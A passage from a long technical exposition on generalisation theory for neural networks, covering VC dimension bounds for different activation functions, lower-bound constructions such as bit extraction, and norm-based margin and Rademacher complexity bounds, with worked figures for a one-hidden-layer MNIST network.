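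It remains to find the largest n for which 2ⁿ does not exceed this product. Write S for the sum of all the Wᵢ, and R for the sum of all the i·kᵢ. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means merges the factors into 2^L·(2enR/S)^S, and a short piece of calculus then solves for n. For networks with more than two units, the result is

VC dimension ≤ L + S·log₂(4eR·log₂(2eR)).

This is the ReLU case of Bartlett and colleagues' main upper bound (Theorem 6 in the preprint, Theorem 7 in the journal version). They call S/W the "effective depth" L̄, so the bound is of order L̄·W·log U. The full theorem covers any piecewise polynomial activation function. If the function has p breakpoints and its pieces have degree at most q, where q ≥ 1, the bound is of order L̄·W·log(pU) + L̄·L·W·log q.

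The effective depth lies between 1 and L and depends on how the parameters are distributed across layers. A first-layer weight is part of every Wᵢ, so S counts it L times, while it counts a last-layer weight once. In a ten-layer network, the effective depth is above 9 if 90% of the parameters are in the first layer, and below 2 if 90% are in the last. Changing a first-layer weight can change the weighted sums in every later layer, so it has more chances to alter the labels. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that parameters near the input add more to the VC dimension itself, and the networks they constructed to show that the bound is nearly tight have most of their parameters there. The proof also works with shared weights, since a filter adds its variables only once however many positions use it.

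### The figure for network A

For network A, the formula gives:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | 784 × 600 + 600 | 471,000 |
| W₂ | 471,000 + 601 | 471,601 |
| S | 471,000 + 471,601 | 942,601 |
| Effective depth | 942,601 / 471,601 | 1.999 |
| R | 1 × 600 + 2 × 1 | 602 |
| Inner logarithm | log₂(2e × 602) | 11.68 |
| Outer logarithm | log₂(4e × 602 × 11.68) | 16.22 |
| VC bound | 2 + 942,601 × 16.22 | 15.3 million |

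The bound is about 255 times the number of training images. If the hidden constant in the general theorem is 1, guaranteeing ε = 0.05 would take about 306 million images in the realisable case and 6.1 billion in the agnostic case. Shrinking the network to a reasonable size does not help much, because for networks with A's inputs and one hidden layer, the bound stays below the number of training images, 60,000, only with four or fewer hidden units.

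If a computer stores each of A's parameters as a 32-bit number, the network has at most 2^(32 × 471,601) settings, so it cannot shatter more than 15.1 million points. The bound for real weights is slightly worse, at 32.4 bits per parameter. Some of the excess comes from merging the two layers' factors in the algebra. If we solve their product numerically without merging them, the bound falls to 11.5 million points, or 24 bits per parameter.

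The upper bound of 15.3 million means that this method provides no useful guarantee for network A with 60,000 images. The bound does not show that the network can shatter millions of images or needs millions to learn.

### Other activation functions

The same approach gives different bounds for different activation functions. In the table, O(·) means "at most, up to a constant factor", Ω(·) means "at least, up to a constant factor", and Θ(·) means both. The lower bounds hold for some networks of the given size, but not all.

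| Activation function | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant, such as a threshold | Θ(W log W) | Θ(W log W) |
| Piecewise linear, such as ReLU | O(WL log W) | Ω(WL log(W/L)) |
| Piecewise polynomial, such as squared ReLU | O(WL² + WL log W) and O(WU) | Ω(WL log(W/L)) |
| Sigmoid | O(W²U²) | Ω(W²) |
| Sine | none | infinite |

Depth has no effect on the order of the bound for threshold units. For piecewise linear units, the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant unless the number of layers is close to the number of parameters. For units with curved pieces, each layer can multiply the degree of the polynomials instead of adding 1 to it, which leads to the L² in the upper bound. Bartlett and colleagues point out that closing the remaining gap between the bounds for these units would take a different technique.

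The O(WU) bound comes from a different method, which counts the polynomial inequalities that determine a network's label. In a tiny network whose output is w₃·ReLU(w₁x) + w₄·ReLU(w₂x), two inequalities, w₁x > 0 and w₂x > 0, determine which hidden units are active. If neither is active, the output is zero. Each of the other three cases needs one more inequality to determine the sign of the output, so five inequalities determine the label. Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum proved in 1995 that if s polynomial inequalities of degree at most D determine the label, the VC dimension is at most 2W·log₂(8eDs). A larger network may need a number of inequalities exponential in U, but the logarithm reduces this to a factor of U.

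For network A, this second method gives about 912 million, sixty times as much as the first. It does better for curved activation functions in deep, narrow networks, where U is smaller than L². It also improves on an older bound of order W², which is still used, for example in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) for units that raise the output of a ReLU to a fixed power.

### Sigmoid units

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is a smooth version of the threshold. It is not a polynomial on any interval, so Warren's lemma does not apply to it directly. In 1997, Marek Karpinski and Angus Macintyre replaced the lemma with a theorem by Askold Khovanskii about equations that contain exponentials. Khovanskii's theorem also limits the number of separate pieces a solution set can have, but the limit is much weaker, at roughly 2^(E²/2) pieces for E exponentials. The proof has to consider up to W inputs at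 once, each with U sigmoids, so E is about WU. Taking the logarithm gives a VC bound of order W²U².

For a sigmoid version of network A, W²U² is about 8 × 10^16. *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (2024), which proves bounds of this type for networks that process graphs, suggests that their size probably reflects the current limits of mathematics. ("Pfaffian" functions are the family that Khovanskii's theorem covers, including the sigmoid and tanh.)

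A much smaller bound for whole-number inputs, such as pixel values from 0 to 255, supports that suggestion. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, quote it for two-layer sigmoid networks in which each hidden unit has at most N inputs, all whole numbers of size at most D. The VC dimension of these networks is at most 2W·log₂(60ND). For a sigmoid version of network A, this is about 22 million, the same order of magnitude as for ReLU units.

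The improvement comes from treating e^w, rather than w, as the variable. If x is a whole number, e^(wx) is the x-th power of e^w, so multiplying out the denominators of the sigmoids gives a polynomial with the same sign as the network's output. Warren's lemma then applies again, and the bound on the size of the inputs limits the polynomial's degree.

The weakness of the general sigmoid bound also matters outside learning theory. Suppose a network receives N bits and the address of one of them, and must output the bit at that address. If we treat the N bits as adjustable parameters, the network can give the N addresses any labels, so its VC dimension is at least N. An upper bound on the VC dimension therefore implies a minimum network size. According to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026), the best earlier lower bound for sigmoid networks with unrestricted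 weights was only about N^(1/4) units, derived from the Karpinski–Macintyre bound. The paper raises this to about N/log N for two-layer networks.

### Why the method fails for sine units

Sine units can have infinite VC dimension, so no improvement in the counting could produce a finite bound. For any nonzero input x, sin(ax) changes sign infinitely often as the parameter a increases. Because sin(ax) is not a polynomial in a, it has no degree to limit how the sign changes for different inputs interleave. For suitably chosen sets of inputs of any size, every combination of signs occurs at some value of a.

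For example, we can choose a so that sin(ax) has the signs +, −, −, + at x = 1, 2, 4 and 8. We write a binary fraction with a 0 for each plus, a 1 for each minus, and an extra 1 at the end, which gives 0.01101, or 13/32. We then set a = 2π × 13/32, or about 2.55. Each doubling of x moves the binary digits one place to the left, and the sine repeats every whole turn, so only the digits after the point matter. The first of these is 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four inputs. The sine is positive when this digit is 0, because the angle is then in the first half of a turn, and negative when it is 1.

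The same construction works for any number of inputs, so one real parameter can store an arbitrarily long list of labels. But the inputs must span an enormous range. Shattering 60,000 points this way would require the largest input to have about 18,000 decimal digits.

The method also works for sine units when the inputs are bounded integers. For an integer x, sin(wx) and cos(wx) are polynomials in sin w and cos w of degree at most |x|. Huang and Li use this to show that, for two-layer sine networks on such inputs, the multiclass counterpart of the VC dimension is at most of order W, up to logarithmic factors. In their experiments on modular addition, where the network must output the remainder of a sum, sine networks consistently generalised better than ReLU networks. A class of networks can therefore have infinite VC dimension over all possible inputs and still perform well on the inputs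 that occur in practice.

### Finite bounds for every tame architecture

Kratsios and colleagues prove that nearly all activation functions in use guarantee a finite VC dimension, even without any restriction on the inputs. Their theorem also covers combinations of activation functions for which nobody has worked out an explicit bound. It relies on a concept from mathematical logic called an o-minimal structure. This is a collection of sets, called definable, that includes every set described by polynomial inequalities. Combining definable sets by the usual logical operations, or projecting them onto fewer dimensions, always gives another definable set. The key condition is that every definable subset of the number line consists of finitely many points and intervals.

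A function is tame in this sense if its graph is definable. Polynomials and ReLU are tame, and logicians have proved that adding the exponential function preserves the condition, so the sigmoid, tanh and attention are tame too. The sine function is tame when restricted to a bounded interval, but not on the whole line, where it has infinitely many isolated zeros.

The proof first shows that a network built from tame operations is itself tame as a function of its inputs and parameters jointly. It then uses the limited oscillation of tame functions to show that the network cannot shatter arbitrarily large sets. By the standard theory, a finite VC dimension then gives uniform convergence to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

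n ≥ C·(K + log(1/δ))/ε².

Here C is a universal constant, and K depends on the architecture but not on the size of the weights. Other proofs often cover the space of parameters with finitely many small balls and check one network in each. That approach fails when the weights are unbounded, because finitely many balls of a fixed size cannot cover the space.

The theorem covers a recurrent network, which applies the same operations repeatedly, only if the number of repetitions is limited. More importantly, the proof shows that K is finite without giving its value. It gives the same guarantee for network A, network B and a version of A with a billion hidden units, without showing how many examples each would need. Since finiteness alone cannot distinguish architectures, Kratsios and colleagues recommend comparing them by their built-in bias towards certain functions, their symmetries, how well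 they scale and how easily they train. They also expect that a newer version of o-minimality, which tracks the complexity of each definable set, could provide explicit values.

An earlier paper had tried to obtain a useful rate from the same logic. Usvyatsov (2019), in *On Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, studied "binary" networks, meaning networks with real weights and a yes-or-no output. The paper replaces the VC dimension with the VC density, which describes how fast the growth function increases once n is large. It is the smallest exponent r for which the growth function stays below a constant times n^r (or, strictly, the limit of such exponents). For a tame network with W parameters, the VC density is at most W, even where the best VC bound is quartic. Usvyatsov concludes that a number of examples of order

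(W/ε²)·log(W/ε²) + log(1/δ)/ε²

is enough for uniform convergence.

The rate is almost linear in W for every tame activation function, but this is less of an improvement than it appears because the constant in front cannot be the same for all networks. Some deep ReLU networks have a VC dimension of order WL·log(W/L), and no agnostic guarantee for all distributions can use fewer examples than the VC dimension requires. For those networks, the constant has to grow roughly in proportion to the depth.

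## Checking how far worst-case bounds can be improved

The upper bound for network A is 15.3 million points, or 11.5 million when solved numerically. It could be this high because the counting is crude, or because the network can label millions of points in every possible way. Lower bounds on the VC dimension help distinguish these explanations. To prove that a class has VC dimension at least d, we give d points and show how to set the parameters to produce each of their 2^d labellings.

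### Why a shattered set makes learning hard

Suppose a class shatters d points, and ε is at most 1/8. One point has probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d − 1 share the remaining 8ε equally. A fair coin toss decides each point's label. Whatever the labels are, some function in the class fits them, so the problem is realisable.

A sample of n = (d − 1)/(16ε) examples contains an average of (d − 1)/2 draws of the rare points. On average, it therefore misses at least half of these points, which have a combined probability of at least 4ε. Any learning rule can only guess the missing points' labels, and half of its guesses are wrong, so its average error is at least 2ε. Since the rare points contribute at most 8ε to the error, the error must exceed ε with probability at least 1/7. The lower bound that Hanneke quotes, with 32 in place of 16, comes from the same construction.

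For the agnostic case, we make all d points equally likely and give them noisy labels, so that each label is 1 with probability slightly above or below one half. If the gap from one half is proportional to ε, telling whether the probability is above or below takes about 1/ε² examples per point, or d/ε² in all.

### A lower bound for network A

*On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) describes a 1988 result by Eric Baum that applies to networks of A's shape. The points must be in general position, which for 784 pixels means that no hyperplane passes through more than 784 of them. A thin enough slab around a hyperplane through 784 positive points contains no other points, and two threshold units can detect whether a point lies in it. If most points are positive, the units detect the negative ones instead, so at most half the points need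 to be detected. A hidden layer of k threshold units can therefore give any labels to 784k points.

Two steep ReLU units can imitate one threshold unit on any finite set of points. Network A's 600 ReLU units can therefore imitate 300 threshold units, so the network can shatter a set of 300 × 784 = 235,200 points. Its VC dimension is between 235,200 and 11.5 million.

The lower figure, 235,200, already rules out a useful guarantee that holds for every distribution. Any learning rule needs more than 293,000 images to guarantee an error of 5%. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's lower bound for 60,000 examples also applies to A, even on problems that A could solve perfectly, because 235,200 is more than twice the number of examples.

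The inputs in such a problem can look ordinary, with only the coin-toss labels being unnatural, since pictures of digits are in general position once each pixel has a little random noise. Much larger shattered sets, however, would need special inputs. Vardi and colleagues cite a 1997 theorem by Eduardo Sontag showing that a network with W parameters cannot shatter every set of 2W + 2 points in general position, which is 943,204 points for A.

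### Storing labels in the digits of a weight

Deep networks can shatter far more points than they have parameters if the points are chosen suitably. They can do this through bit extraction, which stores a table of labels in the binary digits of a few weights. Koiran and Sontag used this idea, originally from Goldberg and Jerrum, in *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension* to build networks of threshold and linear units with a VC dimension proportional to W², where W is the number of weights. Networks with only linear units have a VC dimension of order W, and those with only threshold units have one of order W log W.

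For a small case, take three stored numbers of four binary digits each:

| Weight | Digits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.1011 | 0.6875 |
| a₂ | 0.0110 | 0.375 |
| a₃ | 0.1101 | 0.8125 |

The input has two parts. The first has three entries, with a single 1 that selects a weight, and the second has four entries, with a single 1 that selects a digit. That makes twelve possible inputs. For example, (1, 0, 0) followed by (0, 0, 1, 0) selects the third digit of a₁.

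1. The first layer computes a₁·1 + a₂·0 + a₃·0 = 0.6875.
2. The next layers read the digits in order. The first digit is 1 because 0.6875 is at least ½. Doubling the number and subtracting the digit leaves 0.375, so the second digit is 0. Repeating this gives 0.75 and then 0.5, so the last two digits are both 1.
3. For each position, a ReLU unit adds the digit to the matching entry of the second part and subtracts 1. The result is positive only if both are 1. The sum of these units is the selected digit, here 1.

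Lowering a₁ by 1/8 changes its third digit to 0 and flips only this input's label. The three weights have 16³ = 4,096 settings, one for each labelling of the twelve inputs. Every other weight in the network stays fixed.

The network that Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov construct in *Almost Linear VC Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks* stores K numbers of m digits using 2m layers and K + 10m − 7 parameters. This is wasteful for our twelve points, which take 36 parameters, but 1,000 numbers of 20 digits take only 1,193 parameters and let the network shatter 20,000 points. In general, the construction gives a VC dimension of order WL.

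A ReLU version of this construction by Bartlett and colleagues shatters Km points, with the number of parameters growing like K + m and the number of units like m. The upper bound of order WU from the previous section is therefore the best possible up to a constant. Networks can reach this bound without growing wider. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) uses bit extraction to show that ReLU networks of a fixed width, such as 11, have a VC dimension of order L².

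### Reading several digits at a time

Bartlett and colleagues gained a further logarithmic factor by reading b binary digits at once. The first b digits of a number between 0 and 1 determine which of 2^b equal intervals it lies in, so the network tests all the intervals in parallel. Each test uses five ReLU units. A block that reads b digits and passes on the remainder uses five layers and about (11 + b)·2^b parameters, or roughly 10,000 for nine digits.

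Larger blocks read more digits in the same number of layers, but leave fewer parameters for storing numbers. Their formulas give these figures for a 43-layer network with eight blocks and as many parameters as network A:

| Digits per block | Digits per number | Numbers stored | Points shattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 471,343 | 3.8 million |
| 4 | 32 | 469,471 | 15.0 million |
| 9 | 72 | 389,231 | 28.0 million |
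| 11 | 88 | 110,607 | 9.7 million |

The general result follows from setting b to ½·log₂(W/L). The blocks then use only a small share of the parameters, which leaves room to store about W numbers, each with on the order of L·log(W/L) digits. Multiplying the number count by the digits per number gives a VC dimension of order WL·log(W/L), close to the order of the upper bound.

The constants still leave a gap between the upper and lower bounds. For the network in the third row, the upper bound from the previous section is about 490 million, roughly 18 times the number of points shattered. The construction also needs at least eight layers, so it gives no lower bound for A or B.

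Bit extraction itself cannot do better than this order. If we read an m-digit number as an integer, its last digit shows whether the integer is odd or even. A network that extracts this digit must switch between values near 0 and near 1 at every step as the integer rises from 0 to 2^m − 1. But a ReLU network's output is piecewise linear in a single input, and each layer can multiply the number of pieces only by a limited factor. Bartlett and colleagues deduce that

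m ≤ L·log₂(26W/L).

The limit for the 43-layer network is 779 digits, compared with 72 in the table. Since at most W weights can store numbers, the method can shatter at most on the order of WL·log(W/L) points. Another technique could in principle shatter more, but for ReLU networks the upper bound allows little improvement.

### Why threshold networks gain less from depth

Bit extraction has to pass a remainder from layer to layer, but a threshold unit can pass on only a single bit. *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a threshold network has k units in its first hidden layer, its output along any straight line through the input space has at most k + 1 pieces, however many layers follow. Adding one linear unit per layer, or one connection that skips a layer, is enough to make the VC dimension grow with depth.

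The VC dimension of threshold networks can still grow faster than order W. People had often conjectured that it could not, because a single unit's VC dimension equals its number of parameters. Maass (1994), in *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension*, disproved this with a three-layer network in which k inputs select a row, k select a column and log₂k select a digit. Its adjustable weights are whole numbers from 1 to k, each holding log₂k bits. One unit tests whether the row number is at least a given weight and another tests whether it is at most that weight, so both are active only when the row number equals the weight. Later units combine these matches to look up the label.

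The network shatters k²·log₂k points with about 16k² weights, so its VC dimension is of order W log W, where W is the number of weights. This matches the order of the upper bound. Unlike deep bit extraction, the network does not need very precise weights. But the number of points exceeds the number of weights only once log₂k is above 16, when the network has about 275 billion weights.

### Lower bounds from information theory

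Shattering is not the only source of lower bounds. Yang and Honorio (2020), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Feed-Forward Fully-Connected Deep Networks*, ask how many examples it takes to identify which of many networks produced the data. In their process, the label comes first:

1. Toss a fair coin for the label y, either +1 or −1.
2. Multiply y by a vector of N weights and add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each entry.
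3. Multiply the result by a weight matrix and add fresh noise, once for each of h hidden layers. The final vector is the input x.

The activation function is the identity, so the layers are linear. Each matrix shuffles r of the N coordinates and shrinks the others, and the first vector has entries of known size but unknown sign. This leaves (r!)^h·2^N possible networks, from which the true one is drawn at random. Each example carries only a limited amount of information about the choice, at most 2/σ² in natural-logarithm units, regardless of N, r and h. By Fano's inequality, every method then picks the wrong network at least half the time if

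n ≤ σ²·(h·ln(r!) + N·ln 2 − ln 4)/4.

This bound is of order h·r·log r + N. With 784 inputs, r = 783 and σ = 1, it comes to about 1,245 examples for one hidden layer and 11,200 for ten.

Identifying the network is harder than predicting its labels because one layer's shuffle can undo another's, so many different networks make the same predictions. For prediction, Yang and Honorio's bound falls to order r·log r + N at any depth, and it guarantees only a tiny excess error. In the example with one hidden layer, a method with 1,245 examples has at least an even chance of doing worse than the true network, but the guaranteed difference is below 10^−235. The bound therefore doesn't apply to a practical target such as ε = 0.01. The classifier in the theorem is also linear, so the result does little to explain why nonlinear networks are hard to learn.

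### What a better bound has to assume

A bound that uses only the architecture and holds for every distribution cannot be much better than the VC bound. At best, it could reduce network A's requirement from hundreds of millions of images to hundreds of thousands. To reduce it further, we have to exclude the worst cases, in which the labels follow no pattern or the weights must be set with extreme precision. We can do this by restricting the weights, the data or the training algorithm.

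Restricting the precision of the weights excludes the largest shattered sets. The 43-layer network stores 72 digits in each weight to shatter 28 million points, while any network with network A's parameter count and 32-bit weights can shatter at most 15.1 million. Vardi and colleagues show that sufficiently deep networks can memorise any n well-separated points with only about √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors, but each weight needs about √n bits. They leave open whether gradient descent can find such weights. Limiting precision isn't enough on its own to give a useful bound for network A, since 8-bit weights still leave an upper bound of 3.8 million points.

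A cap on the size of the weights excludes more, because the 43-layer network needs weights of about 2^74, or 2 × 10²², to imitate sharp jumps. However, the guarantee then covers only networks under the cap, and the best of these may make more errors than the best network overall. Limiting the number of weights is no substitute if the activation function is unrestricted. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) constructs an activation function with which 785 hidden units can give any labels to any finite set of distinct 784-pixel images.

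A restriction on the data, such as the assumption that a small teacher network produced the labels, can rule out coin-toss labels directly. The guarantee then no longer holds for every distribution, and the sample is not enough to fully confirm the assumption. In a sample of 60,000 images, a kind of image that occurs once in a million draws will probably not appear, so its labels could follow any rule without affecting the sample.

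The lower bounds apply to every learning rule, so restricting the training algorithm alone cannot guarantee a low error on every distribution from too few examples. An algorithm can still guarantee a small generalisation gap, for instance by barely moving from its initial weights, but its training error will then be high on the hard distributions. A useful bound for a particular algorithm therefore has to depend on how training went on the actual data, or also assume something about the distribution. It applies only to the training procedure it was proved for, so changing the step size or the initial weights may require a new proof.

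## Using the size of the weights instead of their number

With the right kind of cap on the size of the weights, their number can drop out of the bound altogether.

For example, suppose a linear classifier outputs w·x, where the weight vector w has length at most M and every image x has length at most B. The w that best matches random signs points along the sum of the signed images, so the Rademacher complexity is M/n times the average length of that sum. Because the random signs mostly cancel, this average is at most B√n. The complexity is therefore at most MB/√n, which does not depend explicitly on the number of pixels.

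Peter Bartlett extended this idea to neural networks in a 1996 conference paper and a longer 1998 journal version. He argued that a network with small weights and large margins can generalise well however many weights it has. He in effect measured size by the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit, according to *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017), which gives one of the best-known later bounds of this kind.

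### From margins to error rates

Small weights limit how fast a network's real-valued output can change, but classification error jumps from 0 to 1 when the output crosses zero. The usual remedy is the ramp loss, which changes gradually. For a chosen γ, it is 1 for examples with a margin of 0 or less, 0 for examples with a margin of γ or more, and falls in a straight line in between. With γ = 1, an example with margin 0.3 has a loss of 0.7.

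The ramp loss is never smaller than the classification error, so an upper bound on the first is also an upper bound on the second. It also changes at most 1/γ times as fast as the output, so its Rademacher complexity is at most 1/γ times that of the outputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class then satisfies

true error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + (2/γ)·(Rademacher complexity of the outputs) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

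For 60,000 images and δ = 0.05, the last term is 1.7 percentage points. Raising γ shrinks the middle term but makes more training examples count as errors. With more than two classes, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and 1/γ becomes 2/γ.

The remaining step is to bound the complexity of the outputs using the weights. One method approximates all the networks in the class by a finite list, and another removes the layers one at a time.

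### Approximating the class by a finite list

Let V₁, …, V_L be the weight matrices of a ReLU network without biases. Let sᵢ be the spectral norm of Vᵢ, and let bᵢ be the sum of the lengths of the incoming weight vectors of the units in layer i. Let ‖X‖ be the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the n images, and let D be the largest number of inputs or units in any layer. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky prove their bound as follows.

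1. Cover one layer. The layer's weighted sums on the training images are a weighted average of simple pieces, each of which uses one input and one unit. We draw K pieces at random, with the heavier ones more likely, and average them. As in an opinion poll, the error depends on the number of draws and not on the size of the population: its expected square is at most b²‖X‖²/K. Some set of about b²‖X‖²/ε² draws therefore comes within ε of the layer's true output. With at most 2D² different pieces, there are at most (2D²)^K sets of draws, so the logarithm of the list's length is K·ln(2D²). This step is Maurey's sparsification lemma.

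2. Carry the error forward. Replacing Vᵢ by a matrix from the list changes the layer's output by at most some εᵢ. ReLU units never increase the distance between two signals, and each later layer j increases it by a factor of at most sⱼ. At the output, the error is at most εᵢ times the product of the later spectral norms, and the errors from different layers add up.

3. Multiply the lists. Each choice for the first layer needs its own list for the second, and so on, so the lengths multiply and their logarithms add. Dividing the permitted error among the layers in the best way gives

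 ln(covering number at distance ε) ≤ (‖X‖²·ln(2D²)/ε²)·(s₁·…·s_L)²·(Σᵢ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))³.

4. Integrate. Dudley's entropy integral bounds Rademacher complexity by adding up the square roots of these logarithms over all distances, from coarse to fine. Since the logarithm here grows like 1/ε², the integral contributes only a factor of about ln n.

5. Allow for any norms. The first four steps need caps on the norms before anybody sees the data. A union bound over a grid of possible caps and margins makes the result hold for whatever norms training produces.

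Up to constants and logarithms, the result is

true error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + ‖X‖·R/(γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n),

where R = (s₁·…·s_L)·(Σᵢ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2).

The factor ‖X‖/n is the typical length of an image divided by √n. The product of the spectral norms limits how much the network can magnify the difference between two images (its Lipschitz constant). The ratio bᵢ/sᵢ reflects how many units contribute to a layer's output. It is 1 if only one unit has nonzero weights, and k if k units have weight vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. Because we divide by γ, rescaling the output doesn't change the bound. We can also define bᵢ as the distance of the weights from any matrix fixed in advance, such as the random starting weights, instead of from zero.

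The bound still depends on depth, even though L appears only as the number of terms in a sum. Because bᵢ/sᵢ is at least 1, R is at least L^(3/2) times the product of the spectral norms. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, point out that the bound is therefore trivial once L reaches about n^(1/3), which is about 39 layers for 60,000 images, even if the product stays constant.

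### Margins with true and random labels

The spectral bound depends on the norms and margins of the trained network, so it can differ between correct and random labels, unlike a bound that depends only on the architecture. To test this, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. They used plain SGD with a step size of 0.01 and no regularisation.

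They found that during training, the product of the spectral norms closely followed the excess risk, meaning test error minus training error, while the ordinary Euclidean length of the weights did not. The product kept growing after the excess risk had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth.

The raw margins of the two trained networks looked similar. When the researchers divided the margins by R‖X‖/n, those with random labels were clearly smaller, which corresponds to a larger bound. After the same rescaling, margins were much larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10. Margins for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, were about the same as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels, consistent with the network's high test error on CIFAR-100. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made no visible difference to the margins.

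The formula thus ranked these tasks sensibly. This is weaker evidence than predicting test error across many different networks would be. The experiment also compared distributions of margins without calculating a guaranteed error rate from them, and the analysis does not explain why SGD finds networks with large margins.

### Peeling off one layer at a time

The second method works directly with random signs and caps the Frobenius norm Fᵢ of each weight matrix. It starts at the output.

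1. The output weights form a vector of length at most F_L. The best match with the random signs is therefore F_L/n times the length of the signed sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Given a cap on the hidden layer's Frobenius norm, that length is greatest when a single unit has all the weight. The width of the layer therefore drops out.
3. Removing the ReLU from that unit costs a factor of at most 2.
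4. What remains is the same problem with one layer fewer. After the last layer, only the linear case is left.

*Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) uses this method to show that the Rademacher complexity is at most of order 2^(L−1)·F₁·…·F_L·B/√n. The bound doesn't depend on the number of units, so it holds even for infinitely wide networks.

The factor of 2 per layer comes from the proof. Golowich and colleagues consider a ReLU network with one unit in each layer. Whatever its depth, it computes the same functions as a single ReLU unit whose weight vector has a norm equal to the product of the layers' norms. A good bound for these networks should therefore be the same at every depth when that product is fixed.

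They removed most of the excess by peeling inside an exponential. For any positive λ, n times the Rademacher complexity is at most (1/λ)·ln E[exp(λ·best match)], where E is the average over the random signs. Each peeled layer still multiplies the average by 2, but the logarithm turns L doublings into a sum, L·ln 2. Write F for the product of the Frobenius norms. The images left at the bottom contribute at most FB√n + λF²B²n/2, and the best choice of λ gives

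Rademacher complexity ≤ F·B·(√(2·ln 2·L) + 1)/√n.

For ten layers, the factor in front of F falls from 512 to 4.7.

The product F can still grow exponentially with depth. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) illustrates this with matrices of rank r whose nonzero singular values all equal 1. (The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its principal directions.) Such a matrix never lengthens a vector, so its spectral norm is 1, but its Frobenius norm is √r. F is therefore r^(L/2), and the number of examples needed grows like F², or r^L, which is ten billion for rank 10 and ten layers.

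Golowich and colleagues also proved a version with no explicit dependence on depth. If F is bounded and the product of the spectral norms is not too small, a deep network must contain a layer close to rank one. The output of that layer depends almost entirely on a single number, so a shallow network followed by a function of one variable approximates the whole network well. However, the bound falls with the number of examples n like n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2), as Sellke (2023) also notes in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*. With 60,000 images, it improves on the √L version only beyond about 245 layers, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

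### Which norms are enough

Capping the length of each unit's incoming weight vector does not bound the sample complexity of wide networks with at least three layers. Neyshabur and colleagues show this by making k copies of a unit and adding a unit above them that averages the copies with weights of 1/k. The output is unchanged, and each copy's weight vector is no longer than the original's. But the averaging unit's weight vector has length only 1/√k, so the product of the norms falls by a factor of √k. Repeating this lets a wide enough network shatter any number of points with arbitrarily small norms. Of the per-unit caps they considered, only a cap on the sum of absolute weights avoids this problem. A Frobenius cap also avoids it, because every copy adds to the layer's norm.

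The spectral norm on its own is also too weak. Golowich and colleagues proved lower bounds for a family of norms that treats the singular values of a matrix as a vector and takes its p-norm (the Schatten norms). The Frobenius norm has p = 2 and the spectral norm is the limit as p grows. For networks of width k, the Rademacher complexity can be as large as

B·(product of the layers' norms)·k^(1/2 − 1/p)/√n for p ≥ 2.

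At p = 2, the lower bound does not depend on width and matches the upper bound in its dependence on the norms. For the spectral norm, a factor of √k remains. In 2022, Gal Vardi, Ohad Shamir and Nathan Srebro proved that even with one hidden layer and a single output, capping the spectral norm of the hidden layer does not generally give a guarantee independent of width, whereas capping its Frobenius norm does. They also found exceptions where capping the spectral norm is enough, such as when the activation function is sufficiently smooth.

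The bound also needs a product over layers. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved a lower bound proportional to the product of the spectral norms, although it doesn't include the other factor in R. Neyshabur and colleagues capped the total norm of all the weights, which weight decay controls. A total norm of 10 spread evenly over four layers allows each layer a Frobenius norm of 5, for a product of 625. To show that exponential growth with depth is unavoidable under this cap, they built networks that shatter all 2^N inputs with N entries of ±1. The hidden layer has one unit for each input, which responds only to that input, and the output weights are the desired labels.

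### Measuring from the starting weights

The random weights at the start of training can already have a large norm. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length* (Daniely and Granot, 2019) cites experiments in which the distance a weight matrix moves during training is often an order of magnitude smaller than its norm. Since the starting weights do not depend on the data, a bound can use the distance from them instead of the norm.

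Daniely and Granot consider networks with k inputs, each between −1 and 1, and k units in each hidden layer. The weight matrices have spectral norms below a constant and Frobenius norms at most F. Ignoring logarithms and the dependence on depth, they reduce the bound on the number of examples needed from order k²F²/ε² to order kF²/ε². For networks of constant depth, the new bound is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. But F² is about k for ordinary random starting weights, so the bound is still about k²/ε², which is proportional to the number of parameters.

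The improvement comes from measuring F as the distance of the weights from their starting values. With k = 784 and a distance of 5 per layer, the factor in front of 1/ε² is about 19,600, compared with 15.4 million under the earlier bound. A single hidden layer has 614,656 weights. The result applies to sigmoid units and a smoothed version of ReLU.

The proof approximates each function with a description in bits. The description may be random, provided that it is right on average and has a variance of at most 1 in every direction. Averaging 1/ε² independent descriptions reduces the typical error to ε, so if one description takes m bits, approximating the function to within ε takes about m/ε² bits. The number of examples needed is of the same order. This method is useful because the descriptions stay manageable in length when one layer feeds another.

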